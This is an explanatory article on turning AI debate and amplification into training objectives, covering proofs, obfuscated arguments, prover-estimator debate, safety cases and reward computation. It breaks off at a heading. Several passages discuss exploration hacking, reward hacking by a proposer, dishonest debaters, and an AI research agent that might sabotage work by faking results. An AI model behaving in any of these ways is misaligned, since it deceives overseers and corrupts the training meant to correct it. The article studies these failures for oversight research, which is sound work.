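# Turning debate and amplification into training objectives, and testing what models learn from them

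## Why an oversight scheme is not yet a training signal

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. The problem of giving accurate feedback on such tasks is called scalable oversight. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018. In debate, two AI players argue before a judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, having copies of the model answer those, and combining their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly.

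Both proposals describe an ideal procedure. Before a neural network can learn from either, someone has to convert it into numbers or target texts, and a good deal can go wrong in the conversion.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade

Any training method needs a way to tell how well the system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that information can come from. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, which a program can compute, such as who won a game of Go. Others have a human signal, because a person can label a photograph, steer a robot by remote control to show it a movement, or say whether a car drove well. Tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are ones that one person can neither do nor understand well enough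 to grade someone else's attempt. Their main example is designing a public transit system. A city could wait and see how the system performs, but each data point would take ten years.

People can sometimes grade behaviour that they can't demonstrate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot with unfamiliar controls doing a backflip, where a person may be unable to produce the movement but still recognise a good one. Grading becomes a problem when the person can't recognise a good result either, for instance because an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

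A task can also be vague without being hard to grade. Nobody can write down the rule for spotting a bus in a picture, yet people's judgements about buses are reliable enough to train on. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are concerned only with vague tasks on which "human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's honesty. Approval is poor evidence of correctness on these tasks, and training on it removes only the errors that reviewers catch.

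*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a more mundane example, training a language model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. A lawyer might check any single alleged breach in an afternoon, but would have to read all the records to check that the list is complete.

Developers commonly get around this difficulty in two ways. The first is to train on tasks that are easy to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution and run generated code against tests, but that many practical tasks allow no such check. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Pfau described the default as training on the cases with verifiers, using the model on the rest, and hoping. The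 second way is to optimise something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues take users' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimises the stand-in hard enough may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

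### Debate and amplification by example

The original debate game is zero-sum. Two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, without comparing every possible destination. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any given setting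 is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" compares a debate to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which move is best. This depends on the players being strong. In the paper's vacation example, Bob would lose the argument despite having the better answer if he didn't know about expedited passports.

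In amplification, a person comparing two designs for a transit system might ask copies of the model which design is more useful, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. The cost question breaks up into construction, maintenance and disruption during building, and each of those can break up again. The person then weighs and combines the answers, which involves value judgements such as how much risk the city should accept. In distillation, the model trains on pairs of questions and combined answers until it can give such answers in one step. With the improved model's help, the person can handle somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues stress that the splitting need not be efficient. The model has something to learn from as long as the person with several copies does at least slightly better than one copy alone. If all goes well, the final model approximates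 an exponentially large team of copies of the person, without running the team.

"Multi-agent debate" is a different technique. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds to raise accuracy, as in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). It does not need opponents competing for a judge's verdict. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models for multi-agent debate, explicitly distinguishes it from the debate of Irving and colleagues.

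### What the network receives

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and a program draws an output at random according to those probabilities. Viewed as a rule for producing outputs, the model is called a policy. For any output, we can calculate which way to adjust each weight to make that output slightly more probable. This set of directions is called a gradient, and training consists of many small steps along gradients.

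In supervised learning, the data contain a target output for each prompt, and each step makes the target more probable. The simplest form of amplification works like this, with targets that come from the person and the helpers. In reinforcement learning there is no target. The model produces an output, some rule or judge assigns it a number, the reward, and the step depends on that number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes the core of the update as

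Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the weights, π the policy, s the prompt and a the output the model produced. The gradient term gives the direction that makes this output more probable. Ψ is a score for how good the output was, and the output becomes more probable if Ψ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Ψ is often the output's reward minus the average reward of the other outputs drawn for the same prompt. Suppose the model produces four answers and the judge accepts one, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted answer gets Ψ = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If the judge rejects all four, every Ψ is zero and the prompt doesn't affect the update. An excellent fifth answer that the model never produced has no effect either, because training can only reinforce good behaviour that the model happens to produce. The estimates are also noisy because they depend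 on a few random draws, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse where most rewards are zero or one.

Debate adds self-play, in which copies of one model take opposing roles and each side's improvement makes the other's task harder. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, learned Go this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, applied self-play to a language model by training one network both to propose solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A smaller model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

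In the game as Irving and colleagues define it, each player maximises its probability of winning, which means choosing the best of all possible arguments. The network, by contrast, got 0.75 for one solution and shifted its weights slightly. Amplification has a similar gap to close, between what an enormous tree of helpers would conclude and a model that imitates the output of one shallow layer of that tree, built with the model's own imperfect answers.

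Somebody also has to fill in what the ideal description leaves open. Human time is expensive, so both 2018 papers suggest training a second model to stand in for the person, predicting verdicts in debate and the choice of subquestions and final answers in amplification. Somebody must also choose the training questions and decide how long a statement may be, and these choices affect what earns reward. The rules of the ideal game allowed long critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

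### Four separate questions

Saying that debate or amplification "works" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to write out the whole argument that a debate-trained system would be safe to use, and found that each step needs separate support. They concluded that current techniques could not yet make the argument strong. The division below mostly follows theirs, but it treats the judge as a separate question and leaves out how much damage a given error rate could do.

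One question is whether the scheme's ideal outcome is right. For debate, that means the best possible players would end up telling the truth. Mathematical proofs address this question under assumptions about the players and the judge. Since no trained network will play perfectly, nearly perfect play has to be honest as well. Irving and colleagues hoped it would be, but called this "far from a solid argument". They also worried that many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows one. Buhl and colleagues add that some truths may be knowable only through long experience with examples, so an honest player would have no chain of argument to offer. For amplification, the doubt is whether people can split up interesting questions without losing what made them hard. Christiano and colleagues used puzzles that a short program could split, and they state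 that their experiments provide no evidence on this.

In debate, the training signal depends on the judge, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but the policy can learn to exploit a systematic error. The mathematics experiment shows this in its comparison condition, where the proposer faced the judge with no critic. Reward kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The optimiser was working as intended, so a better one would presumably have done more harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a better reward label than the bare answer does, or than consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed. If the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker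 AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds widely, good results with human judges are weak support for training runs that use AI judges. In amplification, the signal depends in the same way on the person who splits the question and combines the answers.

A game can have an honest equilibrium that training never finds. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest and lose the unused skill of exposing lies, after which one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training can also settle where no small change helps either player, even though a quite different strategy would, and the reward curve then flattens much as it would at a true equilibrium. A capable model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues regard exploration hacking as a major gap in their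 argument and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out robustly.

Experimenters need an answer key to measure performance, so they work on problems that have one. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason and kept the key out of debate training, using it only to score the results. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, experimenters cannot directly measure how well a skill transfers to tasks on which they cannot evaluate performance. Debate can train a model on such tasks, since a judge can score arguments about a question whose answer nobody knows. The training then depends on the judge, whose record on mathematics may be a poor guide to its reliability on, say, legal records or research plans. Behaviour can also shift once a system leaves training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep running debates and updating the model while it is in use. They limit this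 to settings where a small number of mistakes can do only limited damage.

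## What the proofs about debate assume about the learner

Proofs about debate assume two players who already argue as well as they can, then show which answer wins and how much of the argument the judge has to check. The first proof, from 2018, gave the players unlimited computing power. Later proofs limit the players, which makes them more like a trained model, but each limit added conditions on the arguments or on what the players know. How to train such players is a separate and mostly open problem.

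### Perfect players and a limited judge

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, as infeasible. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

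Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and asked which problems H could settle. If H answers the question q alone, it can handle P. If a single player supplies evidence x for H to check, the two can handle NP. Now add an opponent who replies to x with y. Alice, arguing for yes, wins under perfect play exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when there is a statement x that Bob cannot defeat with any reply y. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates cover all of PSPACE: for any problem in the class, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can take the form of such an alternating formula.

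For example, suppose a debate is about how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must say how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and they repeat this within that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
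| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge tests whether 15 is prime, finds that it isn't, and Bob wins. Alice's parts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one part is false at every level. If she had said six, all her parts could have been true and Bob would have had nothing to attack. A range of 16 numbers takes four rounds and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ would take a hundred, but the judge would still do some addition and test one number.

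But Bob has to know which half contains the false count. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which for n = 100 is about 10¹⁵, and adding two to n doubles that number. The theorem ignores this running time because it assumes both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

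More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed how little the judge needs to read. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates could answer the question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. The result still assumes that the players are all-powerful.

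### Flaws that neither player can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a strategy that a dishonest player can use when computing power is limited. The player gives an argument with many steps, only a few of which are false. Both sides know the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither knows which steps are false. Barnes and Christiano, who had run into this problem in debates between people, called it an obfuscated argument.

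Factoring is the clearest example of the problem. Let N be the product of two primes, each about a thousand binary digits long. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, so both players know that one factor lies between 2 and √N. Alice claims that there is none. She divides the range into four intervals and asserts that each contains no factors. To identify the false assertion, Bob would have to factor N, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. If he guesses, he has a one in four chance in each round of picking the interval that contains the factor. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a million, and searching the full range takes roughly 512 rounds. Bob therefore loses almost every time even though he is right, so training would reward Alice for lying.

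The judge can't just distrust arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. An honest player may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking one step rarely shows the judge which kind of argument it is, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring would fool anyone, since the honest player could explain why errors in a primality proof would be easier to find than factors. They worry more about ordinary subjects such as physics, where no such explanation may be available. Their recipe for building obfuscated arguments is fairly general. The dishonest player picks a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong,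 argues that it supports the answer, and then repeats the process to defend the subclaim. Eventually the player is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend anything.

This undoes much of the 2018 result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players can only run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a randomized checker. A single player could establish about as much by writing out a proof. They had hoped that a model with clever internal concepts could guide the judge through a small part of an enormous argument. But an expert's reasons for believing something may have a very different structure from any argument a layperson could follow, in which case the expertise doesn't help find the flaw.

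### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate that prevents obfuscation. Suppose a calculation takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player needs about T log T steps of computing, even if the opponent has unlimited power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. Alice cannot hide an error because Bob can go through all the steps himself. In the factoring example, she would have to write out a division for every candidate factor, which she could never finish.

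People sometimes disagree, so the paper also treats human judgement as random. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

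For this to work, small errors about the raters must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every probability of a human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ, for some modest number K. The number of judgements then grows with K² and not with the length of the calculation. That number can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually loose, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, and a developer could not use it to estimate how many to collect.

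A more basic problem is that somebody has to write the complete argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. A programmer in such a debate would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every objection in advance. Splitting a claim and following only one branch avoids that work but makes obfuscation possible again.

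### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting but changes Bob's job. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of naming the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are off. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice can't do this and Bob wins. A debate goes as follows.

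1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. It scores Alice on whether Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named.
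5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 5 with Bob's probability for that subclaim now in dispute.
6. At the lowest level there is nothing left to split. The judge decides whether the claim is true, and the verdict replaces the program's draw.

Alice's reward in a round is

w · a · (z − p)

and Bob receives the negative of it. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round.

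Suppose Bob gave a true claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice said this was too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability of 0.8 for the claim, Alice gains 0.5w on average for exposing the inconsistency. Bob can avoid this by understating the subclaims as well, but then he is wrong about at least one of them. Alice follows the error down through the subclaims until Bob contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. Because the weights grow, this last loss outweighs all his earlier gains. Alice also gets a small initial reward if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer, so she benefits from telling the truth even when Bob is honest too.

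In the factoring debate, Bob knows that exactly one of the four intervals contains a factor, so he gives each a probability of 1/4. This is consistent with his initial claim that there is zero probability that none of them contains a factor, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. Whichever interval she picks, she knows no better than Bob whether the factor is there, so she can't predict the direction of his error. The same is true at the next level down. The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that he needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers.

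#### Stable arguments

Bob can use the same caution against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. The protocol therefore needs arguments that tolerate some doubt. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If a conclusion needs all five of the true subclaims it rests on, Bob can suppose that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has only a one-fifth probability of being false, but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 5. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims, he has to suppose that three are false. Each then has a three-fifths probability of being false, and ρ is 5/3. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies favour the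 drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

Stability determines how strong the training signal is. Over d levels of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If she answers correctly only some of the time, a suitable Bob can limit her to about that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1). When Bob challenges subclaims at random, as in the older game, he needs about q^d debates to catch a single flaw. In the new game, getting a usable signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With five subclaims and six levels, that is 15,625 debates in the older game and roughly 21 in the new one if every step is a majority of five, ignoring constant factors. If every step needs all five subclaims, the new game has no advantage. The computation Bob needs also contains a factor of q·2^(3q), which is 163,840 for q = 5, so the advantage appears only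 for very large arguments.

When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

#### What the players must know

Several of the theorem's other conditions concern the learner. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that her honest argument produces, which a model that knows things by intuition may be unable to do. Bob must have access to all of Alice's abilities. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that no proof like this one works without some condition of the form "B knows what A knows". Two copies of one model might meet this condition, but a stronger Alice could find arguments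 that Bob cannot defend against.

Bob must also respond well to the strategy Alice actually uses. The proof constructs such a Bob by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth, and each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". They prove that a good enough Bob exists and is not too large, but leave open how to train one.

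Barnes, commenting on the same post, praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original obfuscation report. She noted that the definition of stability used at the time excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The corrected definition admits such arguments in principle, but this brings no benefit because ρ then equals q. The value of the protocol therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent pieces of evidence will produce a stable argument, but someone must then establish that the evidence is independent.

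If a calculation can tolerate some error, debate's second model may even be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, properly motivated, with one of them telling the truth. They use a single untrusted model and a judge who spot-checks the human judgements that the model's calculation relies on. This works if the final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong, and the number of checks can be roughly proportional to one over that fraction. If the answer depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all.

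### A safety case and its weakest claim

Buhl and colleagues asked what a developer would have to show before relying on any of this. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. It works in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each job. The argument that it is safe to use rests on four claims:

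1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither player could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

The theorems about protocols mostly support the second claim. The first claim, that training has made the agent good at the game, has three parts, and the evidence for each part is weaker than for the one before.

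The developer first needs to know that two models of realistic size could play the equilibrium. A proof can show this, and prover-estimator debate was designed with such a proof in mind. Next, training must have settled, so that no small change helps either player. The developer can watch for diminishing returns and check that the outputs look reasonable. Finally, the point where training settled must be close to a global equilibrium. The evidence offered for this is only weak, since it shows that fast algorithms can solve leader-follower games whose strategies and payoffs fit in a table, and a language model's strategies do not. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that debate might be slow to learn even where it is learnable, because turning a hunch into a step-by-step argument could take a very large tree.

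A flat reward curve is poor evidence of a global equilibrium. Suppose Bob has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of producing a reply that would expose a certain lie. In ten thousand attempts, he would have about a 1% chance of finding it. In the other 99% of cases, training settles with Alice lying successfully, and nothing in the reward record shows that a better reply existed. Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying good strategies, could produce the same flat curve.

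Buhl and colleagues therefore want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that strategies the model hasn't tried would not earn it much more reward. They suggest several starting points. A developer could train Bob further while holding Alice fixed, and a large drop in Alice's reward would reveal attacks that the earlier training had missed. The developer could also draw many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further search could find, or train a separate model to predict how much reward exploration would gain. Buhl and colleagues expect that robust guarantees will also need methods that examine the network's internals. The approach is attractive because whether a model is giving up reward is a better-defined question than whether it has hidden aims, though it is only worth asking if the reward is sound.

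The same gap affects a check that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose for prover-estimator debate, which uses Alice's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. Their reasoning is that a dishonest Alice cannot earn much against a good Bob. But she might earn as much as an honest Alice if Bob has missed his best replies.

### An equilibrium that training moves away from

Training can miss an equilibrium even in a game with nothing left to explore. In the game f(x, y) = xy, one player chooses the number x to make f small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0, because when either number is zero, changing the other doesn't change f.

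Now let both players improve by gradient steps of size s, taken at the same moment. The slope of f in the x direction is y, and in the y direction it is x, so the updates are

x′ = x − s·y  and  y′ = y + s·x

Squaring both and adding them gives x′² + y′² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keep spiralling outwards. After 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they began. Smaller steps slow the drift outwards but don't stop it. With s = 0.01, a thousand steps take the players about as far around the spiral as the 100 larger steps did, and increase the distance by 5%. Each player improves against the other's current move, which has changed by the time the improvement takes effect.

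Other training rules behave better in this game. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they keep circling at a bounded distance from the equilibrium without settling. In the extragradient method, each player moves from its original position using the slopes at the point where the simultaneous step would lead. This multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 − s² + s⁴) per step, so with s = 0.1 it falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps.

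It also helps to let one player find its best reply before the other moves. If both numbers are restricted to the range from −1 to 1 and y is always the best reply to x, then y is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The first player's loss is then always |x|, so it moves x straight towards zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend a training schedule of this kind for prover-estimator debate, with several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. Their guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

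Another approach looks at the players' average strategies. A player's regret is how much better they would have done by playing the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep cycling. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) applies this to debate. Its method relies on an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that can search the enormous space of strategies for a good one.

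These results are hard to carry over to language models. In the xy game, each player's payoff is linear in its own number, and convergence proofs generally need that or something close to it. A debater's expected reward depends on billions of weights in a far more complicated way, so a method that converges in the simple game can still settle on a poor local solution. The updates above also use exact slopes, while a language model gets noisy estimates from a few sampled debates. A best reply in the xy game is 1 or −1 and trivial to compute, but Bob has to find the most damaging honest response to a long argument, which is the exploration problem again. A developer also can't get an average strategy by averaging the weights of successive models, because the resulting network need not behave like a mixture of them. The developer would have to keep the old versions and draw one at random for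 each debate.

The leader-follower schedule has been tried with a language model at least once. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used it to train a model with about a billion weights in prover-estimator debate, and the model did not learn the behaviour that the incentives favour at equilibrium.

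## How debate and amplification become rewards and training targets

Debate trains the network to maximise a reward, while amplification, in its basic form, trains it to imitate a text. Each training signal comes from a procedure with several parts, and small changes to those parts can change what the network learns.

### From a debate to an update

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training, a basic debate has two turns. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The judge then reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right.

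A program queries the judge for this verdict eight times. If r is the share of verdicts that favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Using several verdicts makes the reward less noisy. Suppose the judge favours the proposer with probability 0.75. A single verdict would give the proposer a reward of 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Using eight verdicts reduces the standard deviation to 0.15.

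The two rewards always add up to one, so the best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game. Players can also lose reward for breaking length or format rules, but the opponent gains nothing from these penalties. A critique over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a player whose private reasoning isn't in the required format gets a total reward of −1.

One network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. For a single debate the update is

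Δθ ∝ A_P ∇ log π(solution | problem) + A_C ∇ log π(critique | problem, solution)

Here A_P and A_C are the advantages of the proposer and the critic, which take the place of Ψ in the general formula for reinforcement learning. A player's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward that role usually gets. Each advantage applies only to the text its own player wrote, so the critic's reward does not push the network towards solutions that are easy to attack, even though the same weights produce both solutions and critiques.

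When a single network plays both sides of a debate, both players can learn from their opposite rewards because the solution and the critique are different texts with different gradients. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that opposite rewards cancel in one special case. They studied small games defined by a table of payoffs, in which a single output proposes a strategy for each side. If a program scores that output once as the first player, with reward r, and once as the second, with −r, and pools the scores, the two rewards multiply the same gradient, and the resulting terms sum to zero.

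### Comparing each role with itself

The table below shows eight debates on one problem, with invented votes. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm, so the example uses the common method of subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward. The proposer's mean reward is 0.625 and the critic's is 0.375. Training does not use the second column.

| Debate | Final answer | Votes for proposer | Proposer's reward | Proposer's advantage | Critic's reward | Critic's advantage |
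|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 8 | 1.000 | +0.375 | 0.000 | −0.375 |
| 2 | wrong | 7 | 0.875 | +0.250 | 0.125 | −0.250 |
| 3 | right | 6 | 0.750 | +0.125 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| 4 | right | 6 | 0.750 | +0.125 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| 5 | right | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 6 | wrong | 4 | 0.500 | −0.125 | 0.500 | +0.125 |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | −0.375 | 0.750 | +0.375 |
| 8 | right | 2 | 0.250 | −0.375 | 0.750 | +0.375 |

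The first four solutions become more probable and the last three less. Two of these changes are mistakes. The update reinforces the wrong solution in debate 2, which convinced the judge, and discourages the right one in debate 8, where the critic persuaded the judge against it. The critique in debate 8 also becomes more probable. Even so, the proposer's advantages add up to +0.25 over the right solutions and −0.25 over the wrong ones, so on balance the update favours right solutions. If the judge made mistakes like the one in debate 2 more often, the update would favour wrong solutions instead.

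Whether a reward of 0.75 is good depends on the group's average. Here it gave the proposer +0.125, but in a group averaging 0.9 the same solution would get −0.15 and become less probable.

If the program had used one mean for both roles, every solution in the table would have gained an extra 0.125 and every critique would have lost 0.125, because the sixteen rewards always average 0.5. In debate 5, where both players did exactly as well as usual, the solution would have become more probable and the critique less. Averaged over everything the network might write, these shifts cancel, because making one output more probable makes others less so. In a sample of eight they don't cancel, so the update gets noisier. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), on training language models in social games, describes the gradients from a shared baseline as biased, which is too strong for a constant baseline like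 this one.

In *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on self-play with computer-generated games, the usual practice in language-model training is to compare samples from the same prompt. The counterpart in a game is one version of the game together with one seat at the table. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and kept a running average b for each game and role:

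b ← αb + (1 − α)R  and  A = R − b

R is the latest result and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 training iterations, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison run had no baseline at all, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from separating the roles.

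Even with separate means, the critic's advantage depends partly on which solution it faces. Each critique in the table answers a different solution, and a critic facing a flawless one will do badly whatever it writes. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by picking one turn at random and branching there. If they pick the critic's turn, the network writes one solution and then several independent critiques of it, and only the critiques contribute to the update. Say the solution is wrong and eight critiques win 7, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 of the judge's eight votes. The mean is 3, so the first critique has an advantage of +0.5, those with three votes get zero, and those with two get −0.125. All eight faced the same solution, so the first critique's advantage comes from what it said, apart from the remaining luck in the votes. In a three-turn debate, where the proposer also writes a rebuttal, the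 program can branch at any of the three turns.

### Rules that change the incentives

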